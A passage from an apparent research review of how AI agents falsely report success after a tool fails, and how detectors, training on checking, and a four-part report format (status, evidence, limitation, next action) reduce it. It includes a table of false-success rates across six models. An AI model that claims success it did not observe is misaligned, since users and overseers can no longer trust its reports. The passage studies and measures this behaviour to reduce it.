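The detector found more problems with a smaller share of false alarms, so it had not just become stricter. This fits the idea that past failures can show a model what to look for. However, the detector also compared claims with the record one by one, and Yang and colleagues did not test how much the types contributed. The types are descriptions of failures, and the detector was not checking its own work.

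Labelled examples also helped a simple classifier that Advani trained on the wording of conversations. When Advani moved it between airline and retail conversations, its AUROC rose from 0.69 with no examples from the new setting to 0.83 with 100 of each class. The AUROC of a more complex classifier fell from 0.66 to 0.54.

Luo and colleagues trained a small model on examples of checking. The small model attempted a task, then a stronger model took over to check and repair the result. The small model learned to imitate the stronger model's continuation. This raised the share of tasks it solved on the benchmark by 10 to 17 percentage points, 4 to 9 points more than learning from the stronger model's complete solutions did. The gain supports using a model's own work in its training examples, but it may come from better repairs as well as better error detection.

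### Reports that state the evidence separately

Changing the format of the report is an easier remedy. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 invented tasks in which a tool had visibly failed, such as a request to summarise an attachment that would not open. They compared three sets of instructions, none with labelled examples. The first asked for an accurate and helpful answer. The second also told the model not to claim anything it had not observed and to disclose what had gone wrong. The third required separate entries for status, evidence, limitation and next action.

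People scored 3,600 responses from six models. These are the rates of false success:

| Model | Ordinary instruction | Instruction to be transparent | Four separate entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 26.5% | 20.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (added later) | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Amazon Nova Micro (added later) | 15.5% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
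| Ministral 8B (added later) | 29.5% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| All six | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |

The researchers added the last three models after analysing the first three, so they treat the combined figures as descriptive. The three instructions ranked in the same order in both groups, except that the last two tied for Llama. The share of useful responses also rose, from 74.9% to 98.8%, because models with the four-part format usually explained the problem and suggested what to do next. The format came with its own wording and rules, so the experiment does not show which part of it helped.

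The ordinary rate depends heavily on pressure in the request. In the first group of models, it was 85% when the user demanded a choice between fixed options and near zero when the request was neutral. Every tool in the test had failed, so an agent that always reported failure would have scored perfectly. The results can't show whether the format helps agents distinguish success from failure.

Labelled examples could hardly improve on the format's 0.8% on these tasks. But the tasks were short and the failures were easy to see. An agent that received a forged success message could honestly list it as evidence. Asking for detail may not be enough on long tasks either, since Smyth and colleagues had asked every agent to state what its review covered.
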